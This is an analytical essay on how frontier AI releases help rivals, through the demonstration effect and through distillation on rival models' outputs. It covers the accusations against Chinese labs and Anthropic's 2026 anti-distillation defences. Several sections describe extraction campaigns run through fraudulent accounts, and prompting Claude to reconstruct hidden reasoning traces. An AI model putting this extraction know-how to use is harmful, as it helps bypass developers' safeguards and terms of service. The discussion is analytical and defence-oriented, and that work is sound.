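Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, and calls that figure speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training used little compute by comparison. The tenfold difference comes mostly from the two base models, not from any saving DeepSeek made by going second. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So about four-fifths of R1's total went into a model that DeepSeek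 had built for general use. The comparison also leaves out the failed experiments at both companies, where a demonstration should save the most.

### Whether R1 followed from o1

There is good evidence that DeepSeek was using reinforcement learning to train reasoning before OpenAI released o1. Seven months earlier it had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in work on mathematics. The list of contributions in *DeepSeek-R1* credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing the rule-based rewards for mathematics, and Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewarding only the correctness of answers produces long reasoning. The list gives no dates for this work. Researchers elsewhere had also been trying reinforcement learning on reasoning traces, mostly on a small scale.

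The evidence for o1's influence mainly concerns timing and other companies. DeepSeek's preview came ten weeks after OpenAI's, and several other laboratories followed within months. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters article based on unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The two accounts are compatible because a working prototype is far short of a product, and Anthropic did not release a model with an extended thinking mode until February 2025.

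A writer on an internet forum reported hearing, from a source they considered credible, that when OpenAI released o1, its staff thought other leading companies had already worked out something similar. By this account, the others were well behind, and the release helped them far more than OpenAI had intended. OpenAI had supposedly held the method for some time, and press reports and rumours about it had not been enough for anyone to copy it. The writer thinks rivals weren't sure the work was important until they saw the results, and that they learned more from using the model than from reading the announcement. If this is right, a leader that trains a new kind of model but does not release it withholds most of the evidence that it works.

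Rewarding a model for correct answers is a simple idea, so some people wonder why nobody had done it at scale in 2022 or 2023. One answer is that nobody wanted to risk the compute before OpenAI did, in which case o1 may have saved its rivals a year or more. Another is that earlier base models were too weak. *DeepSeek-R1* supports this to some extent, attributing part of the success to V3's exposure to a large amount of mathematics, code and reasoning text, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. If base models had only just become good enough, several laboratories would have reached the same result at about the same time anyway, and o1 sped them up by months at most.

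The dates fit both accounts, so they do little to decide between them. Most likely, DeepSeek already had the algorithm and the rewards, and o1 gave it a reason to spend heavily on them. Ten weeks is very short for a team starting from nothing, but not for one with a working system. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, alleged that DeepSeek had also trained on OpenAI's outputs. But Tunstall told Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that, judging by other laboratories' replications, DeepSeek's recipe probably worked well enough without those outputs.

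### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

The order of events is clearer in biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. At the end of November 2020, it won by a wide margin at CASP14, a competition to predict unpublished protein structures. Academics led by David Baker's group at the University of Washington then built a similar system, RoseTTAFold.

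The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew the outline of DeepMind's design. AlphaFold 2 compared a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species, used attention to find patterns in them, and used a single trained system to turn the sequences into a finished structure. According to Epoch AI, the academics did not know the specific architecture, the quantities that training minimised or DeepMind's other training innovations. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, seven and a half months after the competition and the same day that the RoseTTAFold paper came out in *Science*. The academics had posted a preprint a month earlier, so Epoch AI's figure of seven months is about right.

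On the competition's proteins, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80 per cent on a measure of how well the predicted shape matches the real one, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI read these scores off a chart, and it estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. Baker's group had also worked on protein structure for more than twenty years. The case suggests that an expert team can reproduce most of a result from an outline in a few months, but it is little evidence of how a less experienced team would have done.

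### ChatGPT and the competitive response

A release can speed up rivals even if they learn nothing technical from it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had not opened to the general public. Google learned from ChatGPT that people wanted such a product. ChatGPT had over a million users within days. According to The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, it prompted Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

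Google changed its priorities quickly. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". The company announced Bard the following February and merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April. Investors responded too. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, though the two companies had reportedly been discussing it before ChatGPT came out.

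Part of Google's response was a spillover. OpenAI had taken the risk of finding out whether the public would use a chatbot that made frequent mistakes, and Google learned the answer without taking that risk itself. Google also feared losing search users, which was ordinary competition. The distinction matters less for the pace of AI development, because both led to more money and more researchers for language models, and both would have come later if OpenAI had waited.

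### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic generally does not publish its work on capabilities and also tries to be careful about demonstrating them. The company began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

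Amodei gave a fuller explanation on a 2026 podcast, as reported by NDTV. He said Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race, that "probably the world gained a few months", and that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of the decision. Amodei has an obvious interest in this version, but no one disputes the delay itself.

The secret may have leaked, though. In 2023 a forum commenter guessed, with only about 30 per cent confidence, that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, and that this was a large part of why OpenAI built ChatGPT. Three years later the Reuters report in Daily Sabah partly supported the guess. OpenAI had considered a March 2023 launch for a chat assistant, but in mid-November 2022 rumours of Anthropic's project reached Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible.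 OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later.

The report mentions rumours, not a demonstration, and OpenAI staff were already working on a chat interface and a "super-assistant". So Claude probably did not give OpenAI the idea, but news of it may have brought ChatGPT forward by three or four months. That would cancel some of the time Anthropic gained by waiting, though waiting could still have been worthwhile. In response to the guess about timing, another commenter argued that building a model in secret adds least to a race, building one that competitors hear about adds more, and launching one with publicity adds most. The public excitement that changed Google's plans came from OpenAI's launch.

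### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which it presented as better than GPT-4. Some people in AI safety objected because they believed Anthropic's leaders had promised not to push the frontier forward. Others said they had never heard of such a promise. When one person asked Anthropic, the company replied that it considered Claude 3 noticeably beyond the state of the art and had no policy against releasing models well beyond it. Its policy was to judge a release by the harm the model could do, regardless of what other companies had already released.

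Critics feared that OpenAI would rush to respond to Claude 3. To release its next model three months sooner, OpenAI might cut safety testing or product work, since it could hardly cut training when the model had to beat Claude 3. It might also move people and chips from safety research to capabilities. And if Claude 3 could do something new, rivals would learn that it was possible and could direct their own research toward it.

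Defenders replied that there was little to learn from the release. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a year earlier and had presumably made progress since, and Google had already published strong results for Gemini Ultra. One defender thought OpenAI was unlikely to release anything sooner as a result, and estimated that, at worst, very advanced AI would arrive about three months earlier. The same writer argued that being at the frontier let Anthropic set an example, because other companies had copied its commitments to test models for dangerous abilities. Critics answered that if those commitments were inadequate, copying them would only spread false confidence.

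Neither side had evidence from inside OpenAI, and they disagreed largely about how far ahead Claude 3 was. Later events show that Anthropic's releases can change OpenAI's plans when they win customers. After Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool Claude Code in late 2025, OpenAI moved more resources into its own tool, Codex, according to Daily Sabah. By then Claude Code had given OpenAI a commercial reason to respond, which Claude 3's modest lead on benchmarks in March 2024 may not have done.

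## Training a model on a rival's outputs

A rival with access to a deployed model can distil it by asking it thousands or millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. Distillation passes on part of what the leader's training produced, whereas the demonstration effect passes on only the knowledge that the training worked.

Companies have long used distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the technique to a 2015 paper by Google researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). They designed it for models that recognise images and speech. Google now uses it to make its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

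### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score *z* and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, which is ordinarily 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together.

In the original form of distillation, the teacher and the student process the same input. If *P*(*i*) is the teacher's probability for token *i* and *Q*(*i*) is the student's, training adjusts the student's weights to make this loss as small as possible:

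*L* = −Σᵢ *P*(*i*) log *Q*(*i*)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and his colleagues raised the temperature for both models so that the teacher's less likely choices would count for more. They usually also added a second term to the loss, which rewarded the student for giving the correct answer from the training data.

Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the student gives them 50, 25 and 25. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.97, and the lowest possible loss is 0.90. From this one position the student can learn that the 30 per cent word is a reasonable choice and the 10 per cent word a poor one. An ordinary training text would contain only the word its writer used.

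A developer can do this with its own models or with a rival's open weights. It is harder if the two models divide text into tokens differently, because their probabilities then apply to different tokens. A customer of a closed model usually can't do it, because the service returns only text.

### Learning from text alone

A rival that has only text trains the student to predict the tokens that the teacher wrote. For a question *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the loss is

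*L* = −Σₜ log *Q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

This is the loss that developers use for ordinary fine-tuning, with the teacher's answers in place of human ones. Each token the teacher writes is one draw from its probabilities. In the example above, the teacher would write its most likely word in 60 per cent of draws, giving a loss of 0.69, and one of the other two in 40 per cent, giving a loss of 1.39. The average is again 0.97. Over enough draws, the text contains the same information as the probabilities, but the rival has to collect much more text to get it. Epoch AI points out that "distillation" strictly means training on the probabilities, though most people now use the word for both methods.

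The laboratory gathers or writes questions on the skills it wants its model to learn, sends them to the rival's model and stores the answers. It then filters the answers, for instance by running code on test cases or comparing a mathematical result with a known solution, because a model trained on them will imitate mistakes as readily as correct answers. It uses the remaining answers to fine-tune a model that it has already pre-trained.

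Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found many examples of developers training models on a rival's outputs (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times, November 2026). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to companies short of chips because one expensive query can be reused many times.

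Developers often fine-tune a model on the teacher's answers to prepare it for reinforcement learning. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. If a model solves a type of problem 1 per cent of the time, only about 15 per cent of groups of 16 answers will contain a success. If distillation first raises the success rate to 20 per cent, about 97 per cent of groups will. The student can then learn from its own attempts, and may eventually outperform its teacher on problems whose answers a computer can check.

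A rival can also use the teacher to grade answers and write training tasks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says that some laboratories want Claude to write tens of thousands of new tasks to train their own models on.

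### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number. A student model trained only on that number has to learn to get from the question to the answer in one step, which it often can't do. A reasoning trace breaks the process into smaller steps, each fairly easy to predict from the ones before. The student also sees the teacher check its work and abandon approaches that fail, and it can do the same on other problems. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* gives this as the reason distillers particularly want traces. A trace also gives the student more to learn from. The examples DeepSeek drew from R1 averaged around 5,000 tokens.

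Good traces are expensive to produce the first time. An Economist article from February 2026, republished in Mint, describes how American laboratories pay mathematicians and other experts to write out solutions step by step. The laboratories then run reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each task many times and most of the compute may go into failed attempts. A rival that collects the finished solutions doesn't have to spend compute on those failures. The teacher model also runs on its owner's chips, so the rival can keep its own for training.

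Owners of closed models often hide the model's raw reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. A rival can still train on the explanation in the final answer, or ask the model to reconstruct the reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished response. An explanation written afterwards probably leaves out most of the mistakes made along the way, so a model trained on it should learn less about how to recover from them.

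### What distillation achieves

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares the distilled models with R1 on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
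| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student's score was 91 per cent of R1's on AIME and 87 per cent on GPQA. The parameter column understates the difference in size between the two models, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only some of them for each token. The smallest student still did well on MATH, but its AIME score was almost two-thirds lower than R1's. On GPQA, it scored only a little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, as each question has four options.

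Epoch AI states in a note that these student models learned from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's report describes plain fine-tuning on about 800,000 written examples. A rival with access only to R1's text could do the same. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no examples from R1. That version reached 47 per cent on AIME, far below the distilled version. For a model of this size, learning from a stronger model worked better than learning from its own attempts, and took much less computing power.

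At about 5,000 tokens each, 800,000 examples contain 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. That is one five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1. Buying that much text from Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost $60,000 at Anthropic's list price of $15 per million output tokens.

But the student had to be a good model already. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which for the 32-billion-parameter version comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as all of R1's training. Distillation then added a last stage that took very little compute by comparison. A company with stolen weights could skip pre-training, whereas a distiller must do its own or start from somebody's open model. Toner drew the same distinction when she told senators that distillation can speed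 up or replace some phases of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations therefore overstated what distillation transfers when he told The Economist that China is "in effect, stealing the weights" of the best American models.

The gain in compute efficiency can be measured by how much more pre-training an undistilled model would need to match a distilled one. Epoch AI finds that matching the Qwen students would take several times more pre-training on GPQA and orders of magnitude more on MATH. It distrusts so large a difference between two tests, so it looks for cases in which a model kept about 95 per cent of its performance across many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation among other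 methods, so distillation contributed at most a six-fold gain. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 per cent of the time, although GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this evidence that distillation can multiply compute efficiency several times, though probably by less than ten. The evidence mixes token counts and parameter counts, and neither converts directly into compute. If the true figure were four, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 2.5 times behind in effective compute instead of ten times. That would help the follower more than Epoch AI expects copying the leaders' methods to, because distillation mainly benefits the developer that is behind.

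The gains may also be narrower than they look. A rival chooses prompts for the skills it wants, often the ones benchmarks measure. A few billion tokens of worked solutions also contain few new facts. OpenAI's mini models, for example, do worse on questions that need a lot of recalled knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's broad range of abilities.

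Nathan Lambert, a researcher who specialises in post-training (the stages that follow pre-training), sees another limit. Epoch AI reports his view that a model typically needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many environments. A company that distils still has to build those environments and pay for the training. This matters most for agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, because a student that makes a mistake the teacher never made soon reaches a situation that none of its examples cover.

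The leader can also distil its own models, and it has better access to them than a rival does. Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still in training, so the small models were trained on as much data as the large one. A rival sending prompts to a finished product could hardly do the same.

### The accusations and the counts

In early 2025, soon after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. On 12 February 2026, it made further accusations in a letter to the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The letter refers to DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). OpenAI also wrote that Chinese developers had moved on from collecting reasoning traces to longer processes that combine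 generated data, large-scale cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning. It claimed that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically (The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*).

On the same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It did not say who was responsible.

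Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. On 23 February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it also accused Alibaba of running a campaign from 22 April to 5 June through almost 25,000 accounts (Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026)). Anthropic's figures imply that Alibaba's campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day.

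Lambert has suggested that an exchange might average 10,000 tokens. Epoch AI multiplied this by a rounded figure of 10 million exchanges to estimate that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens. The last column of the table applies the same assumption to the numbers Anthropic gave.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the company was after, according to Anthropic | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange |
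|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | software engineering, agents | 288 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming agents, use of tools | 130 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, programming, data analysis, vision | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive questions | 1.5 billion |

Three of the four totals are far above the 4 billion tokens that were enough for DeepSeek to distil R1. Lambert thinks an amount like MiniMax's could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, and Epoch AI agrees. The fourth total is for DeepSeek, the company American officials have accused most often, and is less than half of the 4 billion. However, Anthropic can count only the traffic it detected and cannot see what DeepSeek took from other companies.

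The token figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. When a model works as a programming agent, much of the text in an exchange is files and earlier messages that the customer sent, and the same text may appear again in the next exchange. Some exchanges may also never have entered a training set. American agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code for ordinary programming inside the company.

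The exchange counts come from Anthropic, the provider. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that wants tougher action against distillation, calls them "provider-reported allegations" that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, but mostly from records that only it holds. It also has a stake in the result, since it competes with these companies and uses the same post to argue for export controls on chips. Toner is sceptical of some of the larger claims, but still considers the evidence strong that Chinese companies distil American models.

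Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model the campaign was meant for. According to Anthropic, when it released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours. MiniMax still had to do the training, but a rival that has its prompts and software ready can start collecting a new model's outputs almost immediately.

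### The dispute over Kimi K3

The US government became more closely involved in July 2026. On 16 July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that outperformed some leading American models at programming. Within a week Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make K3.

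Users had already noticed K3 calling itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that this happened in a significant share of them. This fits the accusation but doesn't prove it, because the web now contains a lot of text by Claude, and a model could pick up the name from there even if nobody at Moonshot had prompted Claude. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers thought the government had not produced evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

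Another approach compares the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI mentions one such analysis that could be read as evidence that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, but Epoch AI does not know how much weight to give this kind of evidence.

The timing limits what Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June, five weeks before K3's launch. Pre-training a model of K3's size would normally have started well before the card came out. If Moonshot used Fable 5, it most likely did so in the last stages of training.

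### The American advisory and the replies

On 8 September, America's National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu uses abroad) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also claimed that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

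The companies have said little. The ones Anthropic named in February had not responded publicly when The Economist wrote about them that month. Alibaba did not immediately answer questions about the June letter, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory (Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026)). Z.AI also did not immediately reply in October, when Anthropic alleged that it had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3 (The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*).

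After Kratsios's accusation, Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, attributed the country's progress in AI to "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American complaints a deliberate attack on China's AI industry (WHDH, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*).

The Commerce Ministry gave the fullest reply on 9 September, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use to learn from each other's models. It added that American companies also distil Chinese models extensively, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States used the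 issue to suppress Chinese companies. It did not address any of the specific campaigns that Anthropic or the agencies had described.

The US and Chinese governments may be closer in private than in public. A US official told Reuters that at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as standard practice but were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no firm commitments. Distillation itself is not illegal, and American companies mainly complain that Chinese companies broke their terms of service. Critics in both countries consider this hypocritical because the American companies trained their own models on other people's books and articles without asking.

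### Whether distillation is the core of these firms' strategy

The advisory's account of DeepSeek doesn't fit the release dates. NSA, CISA and FBI state that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after that, starting with Claude 3.7 in February. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, all after the period the agencies give.

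The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 and stated the wrong period, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and continued to release models under the V3 name until December. In that case, the list is not evidence of how DeepSeek built the original R1, the model that made it famous. Only the older GPT models on the list could have contributed to the original R1, and other laboratories' replications suggest that DeepSeek's training method would have worked without them.

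The list for Moonshot has a different problem. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to use and modify, so training on that model's outputs hardly extracts a secret.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure does leave out a great deal, including earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek said at the time. But even several billion tokens of distilled data would cost less than $100,000 at list prices. Leaving out the data makes a large difference only if one counts what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself.

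The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' work. Scale alone can't establish this. The 130 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected would be less than 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. That comparison is a little unfair to the agencies, because a small amount of good post-training data can change a model's behaviour far more than the same amount of web text. Measuring how much distillation mattered would require training the same model with and without the rival's outputs, which only the accused companies could do.

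Toner reached a different conclusion in April, telling the Senate committee that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the only factor, or even the main one, that lets them follow American companies so quickly. She considered other factors at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese engineers and the theft of secrets by other means. She also said that public information did not show how large a part distillation plays. The Alibaba figures and the advisory came after her testimony, but neither measures how much the distilled data helped the models.

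Reuters found the same disagreement among its sources. A US official said Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design (The Straits Times).

The companies' published research and use of compute also count against the agencies' claim. DeepSeek could not have learned how to design its attention methods from Claude's text, nor could Zhipu have learned how to adapt them. Companies that relied mainly on distillation would also hardly need to use as much compute on experiments as MiniMax and Zhipu do. Distillation is probably an important source of post-training data for several Chinese companies, especially for programming and agents, and it may save them months on those skills. But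 the public evidence doesn't show that it is the core of everything they do.

### A student's dependence on its teacher

Distillation makes a follower's progress depend on the leader's more directly than published papers do. A student model that only imitates its teacher tends towards the teacher's level, and each further answer helps less as it gets closer. To keep improving this way, the follower needs the leader to keep releasing better models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University similarly warned in their paper on o1 that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by more advanced companies.

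Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a stronger conclusion on the day of the advisory. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he told an audience in Dallas, according to Broadband Breakfast. In the same month he argued that the United States could not pause, because China might then pull ahead. His fear of a pause makes sense only if Chinese companies can also make progress without distilling. If they relied entirely on distilling, an American pause would let them catch up with the last American release but not surpass it.

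Distillers could probably keep improving without new models from the leader, though more slowly. Reinforcement learning can take a student past its teacher on tasks with checkable answers, and the Chinese companies have researchers, chips and each other's open models to work with. If the leader stopped training new models, it would presumably keep selling the old ones, so the pause would affect distillers only gradually unless the leader also restricted access. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new measures had reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent.

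### American developers that train on other companies' models

Some American developers train on Chinese models' outputs. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Thinking Machines Lab generated early training data for its model Inkling using several other companies' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Nvidia, which builds models as well as chips, reported in 2025 that it had trained its Llama-Nemotron models partly on outputs from DeepSeek-R1.

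These cases support the Commerce Ministry's claim that the practice runs in both directions, but they differ from what Anthropic alleges. Moonshot and DeepSeek had published the weights of the two teacher models, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation. Thinking Machines and Nvidia themselves disclosed that they had used these models.

It is harder to tell whether the largest American laboratories learn from their rivals' models in this way. Epoch AI has reported, as hearsay, suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models. A leading laboratory has less to gain from training on a weaker model's outputs, though such a model can still be a cheap source of practice problems or of text in a language the laboratory's own models handle badly.

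## How developers limit what their deployed models give away

A developer that sells access to a model can't completely prevent rivals from learning from it, but it can decide how much to show and to whom. The table lists the main measures, starting with those that withhold least.

| Measure | What it mainly keeps from rivals | What rivals can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding or summarising reasoning traces | The worked steps that make the best training examples | Final answers, grades, practice tasks |
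| Screening requests | Answers to requests that look like attempts at extraction | Answers to everything else |
| Banning accounts | Large volumes of data | Whatever they collected before the ban |
| Giving suspected rivals altered or weaker answers | The model's best work, including help with AI research | Normal answers on other subjects |
| Releasing only to chosen customers | Nearly all outputs | The announcement and the published scores |
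| Using the model only inside the company | All outputs, and the demonstration effect if the company says nothing | What staff carry away, leaks, stolen files |

None of these measures changes what rivals learn from published papers or open weights.

### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning since o1. Google at first let users read Gemini's reasoning traces but quickly hid them, probably because it feared distillation, according to Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Some prominent early research on reasoning had built on Gemini, so academics also lost a research resource.

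A reasoning trace is hard to keep hidden because a model works better on a long task if it can see how it reasoned at earlier steps. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that Claude's reasoning goes to the customer in encrypted form. The customer's software sends it back with the next message and the rest of the conversation. The customer holds the trace but cannot read it, and distillers look for ways to make the model reveal it.

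Even a perfectly hidden trace does little to weaken the demonstration effect. Several laboratories had reasoning models of their own within months of o1.

### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

The most detailed public account of such defences is Anthropic's post of 12 October 2026, which describes three kinds. The first restricts where Claude's reasoning can be used, for example by preventing one account from using traces produced by another. The second is a two-stage classifier trained to recognise and block attempts to extract the reasoning. The third penalises persistent abuse with bans, usage limits and charges for some blocked requests (The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*). Clubic reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

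Anthropic claims that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. It matters which end of that range is closer to the truth. Suppose a campaign had been collecting 130 billion reasoning tokens, roughly what MiniMax's would have collected if every token had been useful. A tenfold cut would leave 13 billion, over three times what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. A hundredfold cut would leave 1.3 billion, about a third of what DeepSeek used.

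Anthropic measured these figures on its own platform. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has independently audited them, and that they don't show whether distillers have given up or stopped using other providers. Anthropic also can't count extraction it fails to notice, so if some distillers have become better at hiding, the measured fall will be larger than the real one. The figures cover only reasoning tokens, so a rival may still be collecting final answers in large numbers. Anthropic calls the evidence early and, according to Clubic, admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

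The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as saying that the system is "roughly as robust" as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons. But a filter protects only the traffic it checks, and from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic did not run its bioweapon filters on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges with its models (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). This gap in coverage does not show that the filters themselves work badly.

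Bans and filters also miss data that distillers get indirectly. According to Tom's Hardware, distillation is hard to stop entirely because some of the data comes from third parties with legitimate accounts.

### What the defences cost

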